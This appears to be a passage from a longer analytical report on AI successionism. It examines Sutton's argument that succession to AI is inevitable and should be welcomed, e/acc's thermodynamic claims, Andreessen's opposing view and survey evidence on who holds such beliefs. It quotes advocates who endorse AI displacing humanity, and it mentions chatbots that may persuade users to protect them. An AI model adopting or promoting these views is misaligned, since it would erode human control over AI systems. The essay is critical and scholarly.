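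## The argument that replacement is inevitable and should be hastened

Someone who cannot prove that a machine is conscious might still say that it makes no practical difference, because nobody can stop machines from taking over. But people can predict a takeover without wanting to hasten it, so advocates have to add a claim about values to justify any advice. Some add that it is foolish or wrong to resist the inevitable. Others hold that the universe is moving towards greater intelligence and that we ought to help it along.

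### Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. One group, the Cosmists, would want to build them because they think creating such beings is the highest thing humans can do. The Terrans would try to stop the Cosmists because they think nothing justifies the risk of extinction. De Garis expected a war that would kill billions, and he thought the Terrans would have to strike early, before the machines became too clever to defeat.

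De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, but his story only makes sense if the Terrans might win, since there would be little point in fighting over artilects that were certain to arrive. His Cosmists therefore have to explain why godlike machines would be worth billions of lives, and they can't do so by saying the machines are coming anyway.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", adopted the name "Cosmist" but not de Garis's prediction of a war. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) includes a list of convictions that he drew up with the Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco, such as that humans will merge with technology and spread to the stars. The word "will" can express either a prediction or a resolution, and the list gets much of its force from using it for both. Goertzel's own values are joy, growth and choice. Valuing choice makes his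 position gentler than that of de Garis's Cosmists, since some people would choose to stay as they are.

### Sutton's four steps

The best-known argument for inevitability today comes from Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. (In reinforcement learning, a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn a reward.) He presented the argument in a talk called “AI Succession” in Shanghai in July 2023, and again in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

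1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole, because people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton told Patel that all four seem “clear and sure to happen”. He concluded that we are going to have succession “to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans”. This is a much weaker claim than that machines will replace us, because the successors could be our own augmented descendants. He was blunter in 2023, when he said that AI “could displace us from existence” and that “we should not resist succession”, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024).

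Sutton was also once less certain. In *Creating Human-level AI*, his slides from 2015, he said that human-level AI was not inevitable, because people might destroy themselves first, and put the chance of its arrival at about 90%. That figure covers only the arrival of human-level AI, and each later step adds its own doubt. If each of the four steps had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a chance of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 95% a step, it would be about 81%. These probabilities are high for such an important event, but well short of inevitability.

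### Could anyone stop it?

People have restrained technologies without a world government, even though Sutton is right that nobody speaks for all of humanity. Nearly every country has joined the treaty against biological weapons. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, no one has cloned a human being since.

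These precedents are encouraging but not very close to AI. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after it had signed the treaty. Manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and nobody stood to make a fortune from cloned babies. Sutton anticipated this difference when he argued that no one could forbid AI because there is “too much value, too many independent actors”. His point about independent actors looks weaker than his point about value, because training a leading AI system currently requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. An agreement to stop would therefore need far fewer parties than the whole of humanity.

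This could change. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton imagined that the core design of an intelligent agent might fit into "something like five pages of code", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). If he is right, and computers keep getting cheaper, a ban would become much harder to enforce. This is a reason to think that the chance to stop may be temporary, not that it never existed.

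If humanity's lack of a common view means that no institution has the authority to halt AI on everyone's behalf, then none has the authority to hand over the world either.

### Will researchers understand what they build?

It seems safe to claim that researchers will eventually work out intelligence. Sutton's forecasting record suggests that he is not especially prone to hype. In the 2015 slides he extended a trend in the strength of Go programs and projected a computer world champion in 2025, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

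But he does not think the problem is nearly solved. At MIT he described his design for an agent, called OaK (short for “options and knowledge”), that would set problems for itself, learn to solve them and build a model of the world from the results. The design needs reliable continual learning, in which a neural network keeps learning new things without forgetting old ones or losing its ability to learn. The Tech quotes him as saying that the field has needed this for 40 years and that “we don't have it yet”. He regards large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as a dead end for superintelligence.

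If Sutton is wrong about language models, replacement might come sooner than he expects, but he would lose much of his reason for welcoming it. He told Patel that living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, and that AI starts an age of design in which we will understand intelligence and so be able to change it. Developers do not design today's systems in that sense. They train them on huge amounts of data and can explain only part of what results, so superintelligence could arrive without the understanding that Sutton is proud of. Patel made a similar point when he worried about great power going very quickly to “entities we don't fully understand”.

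Chalmers makes a strong case that researchers won't stop at human-level AI, and he thought the most likely obstacle was a decision not to go further. Whether people could make and keep such a decision depends on the considerations about restraint above.

### Does power go to the most intelligent?

The argument depends most on its last step, because a superintelligence that gained no power would not replace anyone. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that Sutton described power as flowing naturally to the most intelligent agents. The obvious evidence for this is that humans dominate chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are much stronger. The pattern is far less clear among humans, since the cleverest people do not generally run countries. Sutton himself remarked to Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs, which differences in intelligence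 would not plausibly explain.

The definition of intelligence matters too. Sutton quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. On this definition, a more intelligent agent will tend to get more of what it wants, other things being equal. They often are not, because people also achieve goals through money, legal rights, allies or armies. An agent must also want something of its own, since a brilliant adviser with no ambitions may only make her employer more powerful.

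Suppose that machines control 1% of the world's wealth and increase it by 10% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 2% a year. The machines would have half of the total after about 61 years. This is the strongest argument for the last step, since it requires no violence or conspiracy. But if people own the machines, the same growth would make those people very rich. Whether the machines gain power depends on whether they can own things and act for themselves, and legislators and developers have some say over both.

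Sutton thinks that trying to keep machines under control would fail. He compared it to slavery, which he considered both wrong and unstable, and warned that super-intelligent slaves would be super-intelligent adversaries. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will, so a machine that wanted to help people would not be a slave. Many safety researchers are trying to build such a machine. Sutton's comparison doesn't show that they must fail, but it is a good reason to worry that they might fail and then rely on force.

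The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which the Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas said there were virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he wanted to avoid dominance. The claim about extermination is reassuring only if it excludes other species, many of which humans have driven extinct. In his interview with Patel, Sutton suggested that we might be like the Neanderthals who gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. But Neanderthals were mostly not our ancestors. They were a neighbouring population that disappeared after our ancestors arrived, leaving a small amount of DNA behind, and researchers still debate how far our ancestors were responsible.

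Even if all four steps are true, humans need not die out. In his 2015 slides, Sutton concludes only that conventional humans will “be less important” and should share power. Many people would object to such an enormous change, but a less important species can survive for a very long time.

### Why Sutton wants us to welcome it

Sutton asks people to take “the point of view of the universe”, from which he sees four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. He told Patel that we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate them, or to regard them as alien and be horrified.

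Patel replied that kinship would not be enough to make us comfortable, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world anyway and that he finds its present condition “pretty bad”, so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian in the 1900s could have said the same about the tsar, but should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted. This seems right, because a bad present is a reason to look for something better but doesn't show that a particular alternative is better.

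Patel then suggested that parents should not plan their children's careers but should give them good values, and that we might treat AIs in the same way. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone accepts. Patel thought not, but said that parents can still teach their children to be honest. Sutton partly agreed. But at a conference in Edmonton in 2025, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he had listed attempts to align AIs with people's goals among the calls for “centralized control” that he opposes. If AIs are like children, there is nothing sinister about shaping their values.

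Sutton told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist on the future going one's own way, and that people should concentrate on their own lives and families. He also said that change should be voluntary. These are decent principles, but they fit badly with building a superintelligence. A few laboratories that created one would shape the whole world's future far more aggressively than a family that wanted to be left alone. If most people refused the change, Sutton would have to give up either the principle that it should be voluntary or his advice not to resist.

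His most notorious remarks are about human extinction. The Wall Street Journal asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. According to an extract on Slashdot, he replied, “I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA.” He added that he thought our extinction would be OK if we were really holding the universe back from being as good as it could be. He told Jacobin that the light of humanity, including our consciousness, can go on “without meat humans”.

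Few people think that DNA is sacred. People object to replacement because their children would die, and those children would still matter if they ran on some other chemistry. Sutton's argument depends on his claim about what follows if humans are holding the universe back, but he doesn't say how anyone could find out whether they are. The AIs would be poor judges of whether they should have our planet. His argument also requires the successors to be conscious, so a person who thinks succession is inevitable still has to ask whether they would be.

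### Effective accelerationism and the physics of dissipation

Sutton wants people to accept succession, but he is in no particular hurry. *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), an account of his lecture at the National University of Singapore, reports that he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement begun in 2022, want AI developed as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, first became known on X as Based Beff Jezos.

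Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes Verdon describing e/acc as a “meta-religion” about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and saying that it “has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate”. A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon. The movement's founding notes present this view as a consequence of physics. Verdon holds that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture energy and spread it out as waste heat, that intelligent civilisations are very good at this, and that we should therefore help them grow.

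Verdon was relying on work by the physicist Jeremy England, who in 2013 asked how much heat a thing must release in order to copy itself. England started from a result in statistical physics that compares a process with the same process running backwards. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to reverse. A dropped egg breaks and warms the floor very slightly, and we never see the floor cool down and the egg reassemble. For a simple replicator, the result is roughly

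Q/kT + ΔS/k ≥ ln(g/d)

Here Q is the heat released in making one copy, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. ΔS is the change in the internal disorder (entropy) of the materials, g is the rate at which the thing copies itself, and d is the rate at which a copy falls back into its ingredients. If something copies itself once an hour and a copy lasts 1,000 hours on average, the left-hand side must be at least ln(1,000), or 6.9. If a copy lasts a billion hours, the minimum rises to 20.7. The faster something copies itself and the longer its copies last, the more heat or disorder it must produce per copy.

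This gives only the minimum heat that a process must release, and releasing more does not by itself make anything reproduce, as an electric heater shows. The physics also compares each process only with its own reversal, so it explains why a broken egg stays broken but can't be used to predict whether someone will drop the egg or fry it. Comparing two different futures would require knowing how easily the world can reach each of them. England went further and suggested that matter driven by an outside source of energy may drift into arrangements that absorb and dissipate energy well. He and his colleagues saw this in simulations of simple chemical systems, under some conditions. That is a hypothesis about how life might begin, but it does not predict that civilisations will become more intelligent, and the equation has no term for intelligence.

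The physics doesn't give us a goal either. The second law of thermodynamics, under which total disorder never decreases, holds whatever we do, so nobody needs to act to uphold it. If the aim were to turn as much energy as possible into waste heat, life would not be an obvious way to do it. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, and the Moon only about 12%. A lifeless planet as dark as the Moon, in the Earth's orbit, would absorb about a quarter more sunlight than the Earth and radiate it away as heat. Humanity's total energy use is less than a thousandth of the solar energy the Earth absorbs.

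Verdon would presumably reply that he wants a growing civilisation that could eventually capture the energy of many stars, not dark rocks. That goal is intelligible, but he has to explain why it's good, and his answer will have to mention something like knowledge, happiness or consciousness, none of which comes from thermodynamics.

He has spoken about consciousness himself. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile Truthdig essay, reports that someone asked him in December 2022 whether the consciousness e/acc wants to preserve need not be human. He answered "Yes. Correct", and said he was working on transferring it to inorganic matter. He later argued in a podcast interview that humans are not adapted to live on other planets, so some other form of life will have to settle the stars. This is plausible as engineering, but robots could settle Mars without replacing the people on Earth.

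E/acc has no official membership or creed, and its supporters contradict one another. Truthdig quotes an e/acc newsletter whose writers call human flourishing a core value in one issue and say in another that the movement “isn't human-centric”. The investor Garry Tan has denied that it is about replacing humans with robots. Truthdig suspects that the friendlier statements are marketing. They might be, but people join movements for different reasons, and someone who puts “e/acc” in a social media profile may only want faster building permits. Verdon's indifference to whether intelligence is biological is well documented, but there is much less evidence that his followers share it. Verdon also has a business interest in faster AI development, since his company is trying to build extremely efficient computers for AI. Tan has invested in the company.

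### Andreessen's disagreement with the successionists

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023 and listed e/acc thinkers among its "patron saints". He agrees with Verdon that markets and technology together form a self-improving machine, that governments should not slow it down, and that calls for caution about AI are dangerous. He says that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths a form of murder.

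He disagrees with Verdon about whom the "techno-capital machine" serves. Truthdig quotes him as saying that it may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and that "all the machines work for us". He also thinks the Earth could easily support 50 billion people, which would be a strange thing to hope for if he expected humanity to be replaced. Critics who read the manifesto as a call for human extinction are ignoring most of what he wrote.

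Andreessen and Sutton disagree about the last of Sutton's steps. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen insisted that AI is a set of programs that people own and control, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He therefore thinks rapid development is safe because machines will not gain power of their own. Sutton expects them to gain it and thinks we should welcome that. The two can campaign together against regulation, but they can't both be right about what happens afterwards. If Andreessen came to believe Sutton's forecast, his concern for human lives would give him a strong reason to slow down.

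Andreessen's claim about murder also depends on his forecast. Delaying AI increases deaths only if AI would have saved more people than it killed, a calculation Bostrom attempted with explicit probabilities. Andreessen leaves out the possibility that AI would kill many people.

### From “is” to “ought”

In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a February 2026 lecture, Sutton (2026) wrote that AI can be seen as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, “in which case ...”. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 about writers who move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. Sutton's inference would need the premise that people should embrace whatever is inevitable, which hardly anyone believes. Transhumanists believe it least of all, since everyone who has ever lived to a great age has declined and died, and their movement began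 by calling this a disease and looking for a cure.

A person could instead say that the universe's direction is good, whether or not anyone can change it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks with memory, holds a mild version of this view. Truthdig quotes him as saying that humans will not remain “the crown of creation”, but that this is okay because there is beauty in being a tiny part of a scheme that leads the universe towards higher complexity. He has also suggested that advanced AIs will mostly move into space, where there is far more energy and material, and will have little reason to compete with us. Schmidhuber offers consolation for being overtaken, and somebody could accept it while doing everything possible to ensure that humans survive.

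Complexity is a doubtful guide to value. A cancer cell that evolves resistance to every drug has become more sophisticated, but this is bad for the patient. The universe also does not seem likely to keep growing more complex forever. On the usual picture in cosmology, the stars eventually burn out and everything ends up cold, thinly spread and close to uniform, which would be the best state of the universe if the latest stage were always the best.

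Williams denies that there is a cosmic point of view, and Vox echoes him. This objection also counts against Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe. It is less effective against Shiller, because the happy artificial minds he describes could care about their own lives as much as we care about ours.

Critics of inevitability also ask why its believers bother to campaign. NUS reports that Sutton, in his lecture in Singapore, called AI “the inevitable next step in the development of the universe” and told the audience that “we just have to resist the calls for centralised control”. If nothing can stop AI, those calls can't stop it, and resisting them is a waste of effort.

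Sutton reasonably answers that the event is inevitable but its timing and quality are not. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. On this reading, he is campaigning for a good succession, with many independent developers cooperating rather than a few authorities in charge. But he thereby concedes most of what his opponents want, because timing matters a lot to people who are alive. The table assumes that superintelligence has a fixed chance of arriving in each decade until it does.

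| Chance in each decade | Average wait | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 years | 99.9% |
| 20% | 50 years | 89% |
| 5% | 200 years | 40% |
| 1% | 1,000 years | 10% |

Superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually in every row, so Sutton's claim is true in all of them. Moving the world from the top row to the third would not prevent its arrival, but would give several generations the chance to live out their lives and to find out whether machines can be conscious. According to Rifat, participants in the 2023 discussion agreed that technological progress can look inevitable, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so individual decisions can matter. Anyone who accepts this needs a reason to hasten superintelligence other than its inevitability.

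## How the beliefs spread, and how many people hold them

These beliefs spread mainly through small societies, conferences and mailing lists long before podcasts brought Sutton's and Verdon's arguments to large audiences. Several of the organisations surveyed their own members, and pollsters have recently asked the general public related questions. Nobody has counted the people who want AI to replace humanity, so any estimate must rely on indirect evidence.

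### From a mailing list to an association

The Extropians' email list let people who lived far apart discuss uploading and thinking machines every day. James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012) describes the Extropians as aligned with anarcho-capitalism. They expected nanotechnology to let people live indefinitely, believed the state would become irrelevant, and blamed government regulation for the slow pace of science and medicine.

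The World Transhumanist Association, which was open to people of any politics, grew quickly in the 2000s and had chapters or allied groups in dozens of countries. Hughes, a former executive director and so not a neutral source, acknowledges that becoming respectable meant the association stopped promising sudden, imminent change. The Singularitarians took up that promise, and Hughes thinks they soon gained an advantage over the mainstream transhumanists. He adds that most Singularitarians expected the singularity by 2050, while only a minority of transhumanists did.

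### Donors, summits and a university

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for its early work. Peter Thiel, its best-known donor, offered in 2006 to match up to $100,000 of other people's gifts and eventually gave more than $1 million in total.

From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran public conferences called the Singularity Summits, the first of them at Stanford University. Speakers included Kurzweil and Bostrom, but also the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who opposes the whole programme, so appearing at a Summit was not a reliable sign of belief. Probably the most consequential meeting took place in 2010, when Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind, met Thiel through that year's Summit. Thiel shared their interest in the subject and became one of their first investors. The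 Summits therefore helped create one of the leading AI laboratories, but this does not show that any of them wanted machines to replace people.

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. It mostly sells courses to executives and entrepreneurs, and is not a university in the usual sense. Hughes (2013) complained in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* that libertarians such as Thiel and Diamandis treat inequality and global warming as irrelevant because they expect the singularity to solve everything.

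Singularity University, a training business, took over the Summits in 2012, and with them the optimistic side of the programme. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and increasingly warned against building superintelligence at all. As a result, some of the money that donors gave to bring about the singularity ended up supporting its best-known opponents.

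### Groups that took religious form

A few believers founded religious organisations. Martine Rothblatt, an American entrepreneur in satellite radio and pharmaceuticals, started Terasem, which teaches that death is optional and God is technological. It encourages people to store records of their lives, from which future software might reconstruct them, much as Kurzweil hopes to recreate his father.

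The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) had 120 members at the end of 2010, about 40% of them in Utah. Of the members, 77% belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and all supported the Transhumanist Declaration. Their politics were mixed. About half (51%) called themselves progressive on cultural questions, and 35% called themselves conservative on economic ones.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, came much closer to successionism. In 2015 he set up a church called Way of the Future to promote a godhead based on AI, and he said he wanted a peaceful transfer of control over the planet from humans to whatever came next. Journalists around the world wrote about the church, but it had only $175,172 when he closed it in 2020 and gave the money to a civil rights charity. He announced a revival in 2023.

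### The Worthy Successor symposium

More recently, Faggella has hosted gatherings for people who share his interest in worthy successors. He held one in 2025 in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, and another that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel of Vox attended the invitation-only New York event on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name.

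According to Samuel, the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it now like a torch but might not be the best carrier. If AI could spread consciousness much further and experience kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly.

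Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI could remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella called him brave and joked that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which was also a fair guess about how unusual the audience was.

Some of the guests later went for drinks on a hotel balcony, where they turned out to want different things. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from one of the major AI companies thought it would be acceptable if humans did not survive, because the systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Other guests were transhumanists who hoped to keep some version of humanity going.

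Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her article is good evidence that some people at major AI companies hold the view and will defend it in private, but weaker evidence of how common it is. Samuel and Carson both attended and disagreed with the view, so attendance does not establish agreement. She does not say how many guests came from each company or how senior they were. The promise of anonymity probably made people more candid, but it also prevents readers from learning whether the cheerful researcher runs a large team or had just joined one.

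### Why the idea might appeal to people who build AI

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, has suggested why the view might spread among such people in particular. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, treats ideas as things that compete for room in people's minds. One way for an idea to win is to relieve a tension between other things a person believes. People who work on AI, he argues, live with several such tensions:

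- They know the argument that humans would struggle to control minds much more powerful than their own, and they are helping to build such minds. They also want to think of themselves as good people.
- They expect AI to make human skill and achievement matter less, which is sad even if nobody dies.
- They find the prospect of human extinction dreadful to think about.
- They want to be on the winning side, and AI looks like the winning side.
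- They have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better, and the warnings about AI contradict this.

Successionism relieves all of these tensions. If AI is a worthy heir, the people building it are heroes, humanity's obsolescence is a kind of promotion, and extinction is a stage in something larger. Kulveit thinks the ideology combines older ideas that were already popular, such as Moravec's image of machines as children, the campaign against speciesism, and the belief that history has a direction. He also thinks AI systems may spread a softer version of it, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious and bonds with its user may persuade the user to protect it.

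He thinks fewer AI developers resolve the tension through successionism than by telling themselves that the risk is low, or that responsible people should build the technology before irresponsible ones do.

Kulveit's account is plausible, but it is an untested psychological hypothesis. He supports it mainly with quotations from successionists, which don't establish why they came to hold their views. He says he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but that his account concerns why it spreads, whether or not it is true. Showing that a belief is comforting would not show that it is false. A similar explanation could also apply to opponents of AI, since it is flattering to be one of the few people who can see a catastrophe coming.

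The history only partly fits Kulveit's account. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when building a robot that could cross a cluttered room was an achievement, so he had little reason to feel guilty about imminent superintelligence. Hanson is an economist and Shiller a philosopher. The account might still explain why people at AI companies are receptive to an argument that others invented.

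A simpler explanation than Kulveit's is that people who already admire the idea of artificial minds choose careers in AI. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking people about replacement before they join an AI company and again a year or two later. If Kulveit is right, support should rise after they join, especially among those who think AI is dangerous, because people who never worried have no tension to relieve. If the simpler explanation is right, new recruits should already be unusually sympathetic to replacement when they join.

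### What transhumanists told their own organisations

The most detailed evidence about committed believers dates from 2004 and 2005, when the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members and more than 1,100 replied. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) lists the ten statements that drew the most agreement in 2005. The table gives the five most relevant to the beliefs behind replacement.

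| Statement | Members who agreed |
|---|---|
| People have a right to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities | 95% |
| It would be good if people could become many times more intelligent | 92% |
| My ethical code advocates the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial intellects | 81% |
| It would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer | 80% |
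| I would consider uploading my mind if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person | 78% |

Since 81% of these members endorsed the well-being of artificial intellects and 78% would consider uploading, at least 59% must have given both answers. None of the five statements is about whether superintelligence should replace humanity. Uploading is a way to go on living, so a successionist who did not mind dying could have answered no to that question.

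The association also wanted to use the ten statements as a test of whether someone was a transhumanist. Agreeing with five was enough, and 96% of the members passed. But five of the statements cover abortion rights, openness to new technology, concern for sentient beings of every kind, and the beliefs that progress comes from human effort and that life's meaning comes from human responsibility, not revelation. A secular liberal who agreed with those five would pass even if she had no wish to change her own body.

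A test like this would greatly overestimate the size of the movement. If one person in every thousand were a transhumanist and a fifth of everyone else passed, then in a group of 100,000 people, 96 of the 100 transhumanists would pass along with 19,980 others. Fewer than 1 in 200 of those who passed would be transhumanists.

About a quarter of the members had some religious or spiritual identity, and 93% expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, so at least 17% fit both descriptions. Hughes also reports a separate pilot study of 430 people, in which a third of the atheists and agnostics supported scanning and uploading minds, compared with 10 to 20% of firm believers in God. Religious belief evidently does not rule out an interest in living as a machine.

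The association released a third survey in January 2008. Reynolds (2008) discussed selected results in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a post on the website of an organisation critical of human genetic modification. Of the respondents, 90% were male, and almost a third expected new technologies to cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Only 46% believed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds concluded that a majority foresaw serious conflict, and that many members were happy to promote technologies they expected to have terrible results.

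The figures don't fully support his conclusion, because people who did not agree that coexistence was possible may have been unsure, or may have expected posthumans to settle somewhere else. "Cataclysmic" suggests disaster, but some Singularitarians used such language for changes they hoped for. Even so, the result is striking. The Declaration included a promise to care for humans and posthumans alike, yet only 46% of the members who replied were confident that the two could share a society.

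Later surveys relied on website readers who chose to take part. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) describes a 49-question survey that Terasem paid for, which received 818 responses in nine days. Many respondents wanted greater intelligence, longer lives and less need for sleep, but people willing to answer that many questions on the subject were probably already interested in it.

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) polled its own readers in 2009. *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, an IEET report written while the poll was still open, reported that about one respondent in ten agreed that the first person to live a thousand years had already been born. Even fewer of these readers thought that uploading was bound to happen, though 78% of the association's members would have considered being uploaded.

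The institute asked its readers again in 2013. Hughes found that almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. Radical leftists were more likely than everyone else to support singularitarianism (58% to 45%), although its best-known backers were libertarians. Only 52% of its supporters agreed that technology would cause an abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050. Hughes said he did not know what the others meant by the singularity, or whether they all thought it would be a good thing.

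### How many AI developers agree

These surveys covered people who had joined transhumanist groups or visited their websites. The opinions of people who build AI matter much more, but there is far less evidence about them. AI researchers have estimated the likelihood of human extinction in large surveys, but there seems to be no published survey of a representative sample on whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

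The often-repeated figure that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept AI replacing humanity is a guess based on impressions from conversations, which are a poor way to measure a rare opinion. Suppose only 2% of developers hold the view, but they are four times as likely as their colleagues to bring up the end of humanity with an acquaintance. They would then make up about 7.5% of the developers who raised the subject, and an honest estimate based on those conversations would fall in the middle of the range. The estimate could also be too low, since Samuel found that successionists know their view is taboo, and some of them may not voice it.

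An anonymous survey could show fairly cheaply how many developers hold the belief. If 1,000 developers chosen at random all replied and 7.5% said yes, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points either way. The wording would be harder to get right than the sample. Someone can accept that our descendants may be machines in ten thousand years without agreeing that a company may kill everybody next year, but a question about "replacement" would count both views as the same.

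The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over from our species but reject AI successionism, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. A count of successionists would therefore leave out most of the people Torres considers important. Torres is right that the count depends on the label, but a broader count would also include Kurzweil, who hopes that everyone will have the chance to merge with AI. Whether he wants to end humanity or extend it depends on whether a person survives uploading, and a survey that put him in the same category as Sutton would assume that the person does not.

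Even public statements are hard to classify. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be “a great success condition for a biological bootloader”. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took this to mean that machines should replace us. Yet six months earlier Musk had told a court about defending humanity against Larry Page. The post alone doesn't show whether he has changed his mind or thinks that humans can launch superintelligence and live alongside it.

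The anecdotes from inside the companies also differ. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes an acquaintance at a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He said that he would have preferred a different outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he was much more afraid that we might all die. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had already found this way of thinking common there. Both her acquaintance and the researcher on Samuel's balcony expected humans to lose control, but her acquaintance dreaded extinction and the researcher did not mind it, so a survey about control alone would not distinguish their views.

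### What the public thinks

Most of the public has never heard of successionism, and pollsters have not asked about it directly, but they have asked about the future that AI companies describe as success. Blue Rose Research surveyed a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults, and Teslo published the results in *Building an unpopular world* (November 2026).

| Position | Share of respondents |
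|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

With a sample of this size, random error is only about two percentage points either way, too small to overturn the majorities. The other 41% do not necessarily welcome a world run by superintelligence. On the question about work, 20% liked the idea and 15% were unsure, and those outside the majority on the other questions probably also include many people with no firm opinion. At least 14% rejected being ruled by superintelligent AI without wanting to prevent it from existing.

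Teslo reads the results as a rejection of “AI gone right”. That seems fair, although the figures do not show why people objected. Someone who opposes a world without work may love her job, or may doubt that anyone would pay her once she lost it.

A survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* similarly found that Americans were fairly comfortable with AI having a role in decisions but did not want it to make the final decision. By 59% to 25%, they preferred strict regulation of AI to minimal regulation to promote innovation. The share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Among people who used AI every day, 48% were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans.

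Opinions about superintelligence may be less settled than these majorities suggest. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed American adults in October 2025 and found that their knowledge of AI was broad but shallow. While 46% used AI tools at least weekly, 44% had used them minimally or not at all, and just under half could accurately judge whether AI can deceive people. The institute presented the survey under a confident headline, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Its campaigning is a reason to examine its questions closely, but the Blue Rose and Rutgers results are similar.

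Most Americans reject the idea of living under superintelligent rulers, so support for humanity dying out to make room for them is presumably even lower. They might feel differently about a distant future in which their descendants had gradually become machines, but no pollster seems to have asked them.

### From belief to decisions

Membership is the best-documented form of support, and it is small. The organisations could gather only about a thousand replies worldwide, and the Mormon association also had few members. Many members of these groups were transhumanists who wanted to live longer but had not endorsed replacing humanity. The symposium audiences include people with far more influence, but nobody has published a list of attendees or asked them all what they believe.

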